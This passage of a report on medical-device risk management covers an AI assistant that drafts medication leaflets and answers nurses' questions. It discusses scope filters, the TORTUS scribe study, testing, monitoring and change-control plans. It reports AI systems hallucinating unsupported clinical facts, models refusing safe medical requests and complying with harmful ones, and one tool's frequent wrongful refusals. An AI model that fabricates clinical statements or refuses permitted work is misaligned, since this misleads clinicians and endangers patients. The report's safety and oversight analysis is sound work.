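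The message the nurse sees after a block also matters. The two filters only rejected the question, and the benchmark gave them almost no credit for helpfulness because a bare rejection contains no clinical guidance. A better response would be: "The record contains no order about stopping this medicine for the procedure. Please ask the prescriber." This gives the nurse the relevant fact and a next step, so the nurse has less reason to keep rephrasing the question until the assistant answers it.

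A disclaimer is the last resort, and the manufacturer can't count on the model to supply one. The share of language-model outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). The manufacturer can easily add a disclaimer with ordinary code, but it may not change what people do. In the user study *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion, depending on the scenario. The participants were seeking advice about symptoms, so the result may not apply to nurses. According to MHRA, a disclaimer is also a passive control, which doesn't stop a model from producing out-of-scope content.

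### The TORTUS study

The best evidence on scope controls in real use comes from TORTUS, the company behind the CREOLA framework, which tested two controls on its own AI scribe in the second phase of the AI Airlock. The scribe's intended purpose is to document consultations, not to support clinical decisions. The first control, a hallucination filter, compares the draft note with the transcript and any context the clinician has typed, then removes or rewrites anything those sources don't support. The second, a guardrail, limits what typed context can make the scribe do, for example by refusing requests for treatment recommendations.

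TORTUS called out-of-scope content "drift" and measured it in three steps:

1. Software split each note into chunks of text and identified those that the source material did not support.
2. For each unsupported chunk, GPT-5.2 answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it would change a diagnosis, whether it would change a medication, and whether it could plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way.
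3. A chunk with at least one "yes" counted as drift.

The company ran 580 real consultations through all four combinations of the two controls, without showing the results to clinicians. Because each consultation went through every combination, differences between patients can't explain the results.

| Controls switched on | Notes with any drift | Average share of a note's chunks with drift |
|---|---|---|
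| Neither | 39% | 2.9% |
| Guardrail only | 30% | 2.8% |
| Filter only | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 20% | 1.3% |

TORTUS also gives the last figure as 1.2%. The two columns differ because a note counts as drifting if even one of its chunks drifts. Neither column measures how often notes cause harm or contain treatment advice. In one example of drift, a note stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, though nobody had said so in the consultation. That hallucination might mislead a doctor, whereas the assistant's scope case involves advice that may be sound.

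The filter's effect was large and statistically significant. Part of that effect follows from the method, because the filter removes unsupported text and only unsupported text can count as drift. The judge was also a language model, and TORTUS had a commercial interest in the result. But the filter removed statements that could have influenced care, and it worked about equally well with and without typed context.

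The guardrail worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect on the share of chunks with drift in real use. In the tests, drift appeared in 56% of notes with neither control, 42% with the guardrail alone and 10% with both. The testers had added a problematic instruction to every consultation. Real clinicians typed context in only about 15% of theirs and rarely tried to misuse it, so the guardrail had very little to block.

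The guardrail can stay in the risk file as a control for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 14971 covers even when it is rare. But TORTUS could not use the guardrail's success in virtual tests as evidence of less drift in ordinary consultations. The assistant's team would make the same mistake if it tested the scope check only on hostile questions, because most out-of-scope questions on a ward will come from nurses who want to know what to do.

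### Verifying that a control is present and that it works

A risk control can easily be implemented as specified and still be ineffective. According to BSI, a manufacturer can check implementation during design verification, which tests whether the team built what it specified, and effectiveness during design validation, which tests whether the product meets its users' needs.

| Control | Evidence that it is present | Evidence that it works |
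|---|---|---|
| Code writes the dosing line | Tests of every frequency code in the release version | Finished leaflets match a random sample of records |
| Record shown beside the draft | The correct entry appears on every type of ward computer | Reviewers miss fewer planted errors with the display than without it |
| Scope check | Logs show that every answer passes through it | Treatment advice rarely reaches the screen |
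| Disclaimer | The text appears beside the question box | Nurses who see it contact the prescriber more often |

A software tester can do most of the second column quickly. The third requires realistic inputs and, in two of the rows, nurses. A team under time pressure may be tempted to treat finishing the second column as proof of the third.

To verify effectiveness, the team needs a requirement that the product can clearly pass or fail. The table gives one for each case.

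| | Dose case | Scope case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No draft reaches the reviewer with a frequency that differs from the record | The assistant does not recommend a treatment decision, and it refers such questions to the prescriber |
| Test population | 3,000 different records with a weekly medicine in a coded field, drawn at random from the hospitals that will use the product | 300 treatment questions based on real calls from nurses to hospital pharmacists, no two from the same template, plus 300 questions that the record can answer |
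| Method | One run per record; code compares each draft with its record, and a pharmacist reads any draft that the code can't interpret | One run per question; two pharmacists judge each answer, and an objection from either counts as a failure |
| Pass criterion | No wrong frequencies; at most 60 correct drafts blocked | No treatment recommendations, and a referral every time; at most 6 wrongful refusals |

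In both tests, the team must not have used the records or questions during development.

The sample size in the dose case comes from the acceptability criteria, which require an output error rate, g, below about 0.17%. If 3,000 drafts were checked without an error, the upper bound on g would be 0.1%. The margin allows for some error in the assumed m and P2. With g at 0.1%, for example, the assistant would still meet the criterion if m were as high as 0.34.

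If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the assistant still has a 26% chance of failing this test. Allowing one error in about 4,700 drafts would give the same upper bound and reduce that chance to about 8%, but the manufacturer has to choose between the two plans before the test starts.

The team should also test 300 records with a rare medicine separately, since the random sample would contain only about 30.

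The scope test is weaker because its upper bound of 1% is too high for a decision that nurses face every day. Passing it could therefore support the restricted design but not replace it. Limits on blocked drafts and wrongful refusals are needed because an assistant that refused everything would otherwise pass both tests. SmartGuideline's early version made so many wrongful refusals that it would have exceeded the limit on them.

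### Hazards that controls create

ISO 14971 has a separate clause on risks that arise from control measures, and most of the controls above would need an entry under it. For example, a nurse who can't get an answer from the restricted question box may turn to a general chatbot on a phone, which has neither the patient's record nor a scope check. The manufacturer can't prevent this, but it can ask about it in ward trials and make the referral as quick to follow as possible.

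Strict grounding, which limits a product to statements that its sources support, turns some hallucinations into omissions. A scribe's filter may delete a true finding because the doctor examined the patient without describing the result aloud. TORTUS found that its filter raised precision, the share of a note's content that the sources support, from 97.0% to 99.0% in real use. But deleting an unsupported sentence raises precision even if the sentence was true and important. The company considered including omissions in the study but left them out, so it didn't measure how much useful content the filter removed.

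The assistant's dosing code could cause a similar omission. Suppose the frequency field contains "weekly" and the note field contains "do not take in the week of the operation". Code that copies only the frequency field would produce a correct dosing line but omit the exception. The team could have the software block any draft for which the note field isn't empty, but this would give pharmacists more work.

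Safety training can make a model refuse too often without stopping it from giving dangerous answers. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models complied with some harmful medical requests and refused some safe ones. The team should therefore measure both failures after every change to a control.

Staff who see many false alarms may develop alert fatigue and start dismissing real alerts. Nearly half of the alerts from the hospital's rule-based system were false. Suppose the assistant's mismatch check wrongly flags 1% of correct drafts. If it runs on all 200,000 drafts, it will produce about 2,000 false alarms a year, compared with at most 40 true ones for weekly medicines. If it runs only on the 4,000 drafts with a weekly medicine, it will produce about 40 false alarms, and a nurse will have good reason to take each alert seriously. The narrower check gives no protection against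 errors in other medicines, so the team should choose which medicines to check by how severe the harm from an error could be.

### What the controls leave behind

Several failures from the hazard analysis would survive all of these controls.

| Remaining failure | Why the controls miss it |
|---|---|
| The doctor enters a plausible but wrong dose | The leaflet matches the record, and the dose is within the normal range |
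| The software fetches another patient's record | Every check compares the draft with the wrong record |
| The doctor changes the prescription after the leaflet is printed | The leaflet was correct when the nurse approved it |
| The nurse draws a treatment conclusion from a correct answer | The assistant has stayed within its intended purpose |

Some of these residual risks may need controls outside the assistant. For example, scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband could reveal that the leaflet belongs to somebody else.

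BSI writes that if the residual risk is still too high and the medical benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to modify the device, restrict its intended use or abandon development. For the assistant, a restriction would have fairly small drawbacks. The manufacturer could exclude methotrexate and the few other weekly medicines that can kill a patient who takes them daily, and leave those leaflets to pharmacists. The hospital would lose some of the time the product saves, and the software would need a reliable way to recognize the excluded medicines, including when a record lists methotrexate only as "MTX".

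## How is the risk analysis kept valid after release?

A test of 3,000 records with no failures supports the risk file only while the assistant, the records and the staff stay much as they were during the test. Clause 10 of ISO 14971 therefore requires the manufacturer to keep checking after release. BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971* describes four steps: set up a system for collecting information, collect it, review whether it matters for safety, and act on it. The team designs the system before release because it has to be in the risk management plan.

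The manufacturer also has to gather information from beyond its own customers, including about similar devices and non-medical products that work in a similar way. For the assistant, this includes a general chatbot built on the same model. If the chatbot turns out to confuse two drug names, the assistant's team should test for the same confusion.

The manufacturer has to act if the review reveals a new hazard, if an estimated risk is no longer acceptable, if the benefits no longer outweigh the overall residual risk, or if the state of the art has changed. The state of the art might change, for example, if a competitor sells an assistant in which ordinary code copies the dosing line. A manufacturer whose model still writes that line may then have to reconsider its design, even if its error rate has not changed.

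A single incident report can show that a severity score is wrong. Peter (2022), in *Use of Production and Post-Production Information in Risk Management*, an FDA training presentation, describes a maker of intravenous catheters whose risk file rated the harm from a catheter coming apart as negligible. The maker then finds a report of a serious injury from that failure in the FDA's incident database. Probabilities are harder to correct, because one wrong leaflet is consistent with many error rates.

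### What can make an estimate out of date

Five kinds of change should prompt the assistant's team to look at its estimates again.

| Trigger | What it can change | How the manufacturer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | g, in any row of the hazard table | Notice from the supplier; regular runs on fixed records |
| An engineer edits the prompt | g, including in rows the edit was not meant to affect | The manufacturer's own change log |
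| The software retrieves new content, or the hospital changes its record format | g | Notice from the hospital; checks on incoming records |
| A new clinic or patient group starts using the assistant | g and P2 | Notice from the hospital; counts of medicines by ward |
| Staff use the assistant differently | m, and the number of treatment questions | Planted errors; the log of staff questions |

The manufacturer makes only one of these changes, the prompt edit. It depends on the supplier and the hospital to announce most of the others, and nobody announces a gradual change in how staff read drafts. Lenz points out a similar gap in US quality rules, where a design change triggers new verification but performance can drift without a design change.

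### A monitoring plan for the assistant

Suppose the manufacturer released the version in which the model writes the dosing line. The release test put the upper bound on g at 0.1%, and the acceptability criteria require g to stay below about 0.17%. A monitoring plan could look like this.

| Sample | Who checks it | How often | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random drafts with a weekly medicine | Pharmacist | Monthly | One wrong frequency: investigate. Three in 12 months: reopen the estimate |
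| Every draft with a rare weekly medicine (about 40 a year) | Pharmacist | As they occur | One wrong frequency |
| 100 random staff questions with their answers | Two pharmacists | Monthly | One treatment recommendation |
| Five drafts with planted errors | Reviewers, unaware; a pharmacist intercepts the leaflets | Monthly | Reviewers miss 20 of 60 in a year |
| 300 fixed records | Software compares the new drafts with earlier ones | Weekly | More drafts change than in a normal week |
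| Medicines and wards in incoming records | Software | Quarterly | Rare medicines exceed 2% of weekly-medicine drafts |

The pharmacist has to see each draft as the model wrote it, before the reviewer's corrections. A sample of approved leaflets would measure g × m, so a fall in reviewers' attention could look like a change in the model. At two minutes a draft, the checks in the first row take a pharmacist a little over three hours a month.

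The third row gives evidence the team could not get before release, because nobody had a random sample of real staff questions. If a year's 1,200 answers contained no treatment recommendation, the upper bound on the rate per question would be 0.25%. This isn't directly comparable with the 1% bound from the release test, which used only questions that invited treatment advice. If one in ten real questions invites such advice, only 120 of the 1,200 do, and the bound for those is 2.5%.

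### How long does it take to notice a rise?

Suppose an unannounced model update raises g from 0.1% to 0.5%, so that the assistant writes 20 wrong drafts a year instead of 4. The table shows how soon different monthly checks would find the first wrong draft.

| Monthly check | Weekly-medicine drafts in it | Average time to the first error | Time for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
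| 100 random drafts of any kind | 2 | 100 months | 25 years |
| 100 random drafts with a weekly medicine | 100 | 2 months | 6 months |
| All drafts with a weekly medicine | 333 | 18 days | 8 weeks |

The first row is so slow because only 4,000 of the 200,000 yearly drafts can contain this error, so a pharmacist spends 98 of the 100 checks on drafts where it cannot occur. (For an error that can occur in any draft, 100 random drafts would perform like the second row.)

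Finding one error does not show that the error rate has risen. At the old rate of 0.1%, a pharmacist checking 100 weekly-medicine drafts a month would still find one about every ten months, so an alarm at the first error would have a 70% chance of going off falsely within a year. Waiting for three errors in 12 months reduces that chance to 12% and still has a 94% chance of detecting the rise within a year. But detection takes six months on average, during which the assistant writes about ten wrong drafts and reviewers miss two of them. The plan therefore has two thresholds. After one error, the team can rerun the same record and look for other records with similar wording, which takes little work.

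Narrower sampling helps if the additional errors are concentrated in one type of draft. If all 16 additional errors a year were in the 40 drafts with a rare medicine, a pharmacist checking only those three or four drafts a month would find more than one error a month. If the errors were spread evenly across all drafts, the pharmacist would take five years on average to find one this way, so the plan needs both samples.

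When the team knows about a change, repeating the release test is much faster than monitoring. At a g of 0.5%, 3,000 records would produce about 15 errors, and the test could finish within days. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks in its discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad idea for the dose case, because monitoring takes months to detect errors that a test can detect in days, and some of those errors would reach patients in the meantime. It makes more sense for the scope case, where real questions only exist after release.

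### The Safe Summarisation case study

NHS England tested this kind of monitoring on Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarizing hospital stays, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the results. In this tool, a language model copies relevant quotes from the clinical notes, then writes a four-part summary from those quotes. All the tests used synthetic notes.

A language model, Claude 3.7, scored the summaries on five metrics: groundedness (the share of sentences that the notes support), completeness (the share of required points that the summary covers), conciseness, readability and toxicity. A second method used 49 questions based on what clinicians expect a good summary to contain. A model answered each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. The score was zero if the notes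 contained an answer and the summary did not. Scores above 0.7 meant strong agreement, scores from 0.4 to 0.7 were flagged as partial matches, and anything lower went to a person.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Completeness and conciseness improved; readability fell |
| Tell the model to write as a senior consultant | Completeness improved |
| Tell it to write as an administrative assistant | Readability improved |
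| Introduce an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes | No change in the metrics until the testers removed symptoms and other context from the notes |
| Detect users who rely on the tool too much | Not completed |

The second and third results show that a few words in a prompt can measurably change the output, which supports testing prompt edits as thoroughly as other updates. The fourth is more worrying because neither the model that wrote the summaries nor the model that judged them had been trained on data about the disease, so the judge couldn't detect a problem. NHS England concluded that checking the incoming data and getting fast feedback from users would work better.

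The model swap did not meet the criteria NHS England had set. Readability got significantly worse, although no metric was supposed to, and groundedness did not improve as expected. The case study still suggests that such swaps may be manageable under a change plan if people judge what the changes in the metrics mean. Relying on judgment may be reasonable for readability, but criteria offer little protection if the team can reinterpret them after seeing the results.

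The completeness metric was also noisy. It varied widely when NHS England ran the same notes through the system 500 times, although groundedness stayed at 1.0. Nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians. The tests could track how often errors occurred but not how severe they were, and they did not cover bias. They also did not involve real notes or clinicians under time pressure, and virtual and real results for TORTUS's guardrail had already differed considerably.

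For the assistant's dose case, the method has a more basic problem. NHS England compared versions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. At the usual 95% level, with n drafts from each version, the gap has to be at least about:

1.36 × √(2/n)

If g rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and nothing else changes, the gap is at most 0.004, and n would have to be about 230,000. The hospital would need almost 58 years to produce that many weekly-medicine drafts. The test is good at detecting that a model writes differently in general, so it suits the fixed records in the monitoring plan. However, a team should not take an unchanged distribution as evidence that a rare, fatal error is still rare.

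### Agreeing changes in advance

A manufacturer that has to seek new approval for every prompt edit may delay useful corrections. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this by specifying in advance which changes the manufacturer may make without new approval, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. MHRA adds that a plan should cover version control, a way to return to the previous version, and monitoring after the change. For the assistant, the plan might separate permitted changes from those that need new approval as follows.

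| Change | Covered by the plan? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt | Yes | Passes the full release tests for both cases |
| New version of the same model | Yes | Passes the same tests, then runs for a month without staff seeing its drafts |
| Use on a children's ward | No | New patient group |
| Leaflets go out without a nurse's check | No | m rises to 1, although the software is the same |
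| Answers to treatment questions | No | New intended purpose |

The fourth row reflects a recurring finding of the AI Airlock that the type of technical change doesn't determine how significant the change is. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, also agreed that the combined effect of many small changes needs explicit consideration, but were unsure at what point it should trigger a reassessment. If a rule allows each update to lower completeness by one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates can lower it by ten points. Comparing every update with the originally approved version would prevent this.

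The US is furthest ahead with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that federal law allows a manufacturer to make changes covered by an authorized plan without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. However, RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices in a study covering 2023 to 2025 did not have a plan.

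In the UK, the government published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). They would introduce PCCPs only for software that an Approved Body (an outside certifier) oversees. This excludes Class I, the lowest risk class, whose manufacturers certify their own products. NHS England intends to put Safe Summarisation in Class I, so the provisions would not apply to it, even though NHS England used the tool to test PCCPs. NHS England could still follow a plan voluntarily, but no outside body would have to approve the plan or check compliance with it.

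A review in the MHRA case-study report found that EU device law gives little specific guidance on plans for changes after release. The AI Act is more accommodating, because a change that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment is not a "substantial modification". In *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the current reform of device law to add AI requirements, and notes that manufacturers will still have to comply with both sets of rules.

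### When the supplier changes the model

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) assumes that the manufacturer decides when a change happens. If the assistant's supplier replaces the model without notice, the new version reaches patients before anyone has run the agreed tests. Workshop participants thought that a PCCP should not cover changes that the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor. An unannounced model update is clearly such a change.

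The manufacturer can reduce the problem with a contract that fixes the model version and sets a minimum notice period before the supplier retires it. The notice period gives the team time to run the release tests on a successor. The successor may fail them, so the manufacturer also needs a fallback, such as having pharmacists write the leaflets for weekly medicines themselves.

NHS England also tried to predict the effect of a swap by comparing the two models' characteristics. It noted, for example, that the newer Claude model refuses fewer requests, so it might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out. The comparison is useful for choosing additional tests, but it depends on what the supplier publishes, and it did not predict the fall in readability.

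The FDA is considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own applications. This could save each manufacturer from obtaining the same details separately. The assistant's team could not use the file to learn of a recent model change unless developers also had to report updates promptly. The agency has asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect such changes.

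### Why incident reports miss most errors

Incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure, such as the lost "null", but they are a poor way to estimate how often a known failure happens. Suppose g has risen to 0.5% while m and P2 still have their assumed values.

| Stage | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 16 |
| Wrong instructions that reach patients | 4 |
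| Patients seriously harmed | 0.4 |
| Harms that staff trace to the leaflet and report, if they do so half the time | 0.2 |

The manufacturer would receive one report every five years, compared with one every 25 years before the rise. Several years could therefore pass without a report at either rate.

Users are expected to report errors that they themselves missed. TORTUS writes in its own case study that detecting hallucinations and other out-of-scope behaviour still depends largely on users reviewing the output. A nurse who does notice a wrong frequency corrects it and has no injury to report. MHRA recommends considering how to strengthen incident reporting for AI devices, but better forms will not capture errors that nobody has noticed.

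The 16 corrections are a better source. Software can compare each draft with the approved leaflet and list every changed frequency, without anyone filing a report. If g rose to 0.5%, it would find more than one a month, up from about three a year. A pharmacist has to check each one, because the doctor may have changed the prescription. A fall in corrections can mean either that the drafts have improved or that reviewers have stopped reading them closely, and the planted errors can help the team tell which.
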